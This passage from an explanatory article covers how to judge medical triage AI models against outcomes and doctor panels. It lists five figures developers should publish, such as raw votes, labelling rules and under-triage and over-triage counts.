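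Outcomes can also make good decisions look bad. In the earlier heart attack example, the more cautious doctor was right to send a patient with a 10% risk, even though about 90 of every 100 such patients will turn out not to have had a heart attack. Outcomes are therefore better for checking estimated risks across groups of similar patients than for marking individual recommendations right or wrong. These checks need many patients, because a 2% risk produces only about ten events in 500 people. Users of a home app can also be hard to trace.

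No single reference avoids all of these problems. It is sensible to check the model's risk estimates against outcomes where they are available, and its recommendations against the judgments of a separate panel, with the panel's disagreements reported.

### Figures to publish

Readers can judge a triage model for themselves if the developer publishes five things, some of which the FDA's draft guidance already requests:

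- **The raw votes.** Each doctor's answer to each test case, with a code in place of the name, lets others apply a different rule and see whether one doctor is much more cautious than the rest. The developer should include cases with no majority. If privacy rules prevent this, a table of how often each combination of answers occurred is the next best thing.
- **The labelling rule.** This includes the numbers assigned to the levels, the direction of rounding, the treatment of ties and dropped cases, and the number of doctors per case. The developer should give the rule for the training labels and the rule for the test labels separately.
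- **The share of cases at each level under each rule.** In the 100-patient example, the share labelled "send" is 40%, 25% or 15%. These shares also show when a rule leaves too few cases at a level to test.
- **Under-triage and over-triage at each level.** Counts should accompany the percentages, along with the number of distinct cases behind them, so that readers can see when a rate such as 51.6% rests on two scenarios. Errors of two or more levels need their own column.
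- **The model's results under alternative rules.** The developer should score the same answers against labels rounded up, labels rounded down, the median and the most urgent vote, and repeat this for every competing model. If one model makes fewer errors of both kinds under every rule, a hospital can choose it without settling the argument about labels. If the order changes, the hospital first has to decide how many needless referrals it would accept to avoid one miss.
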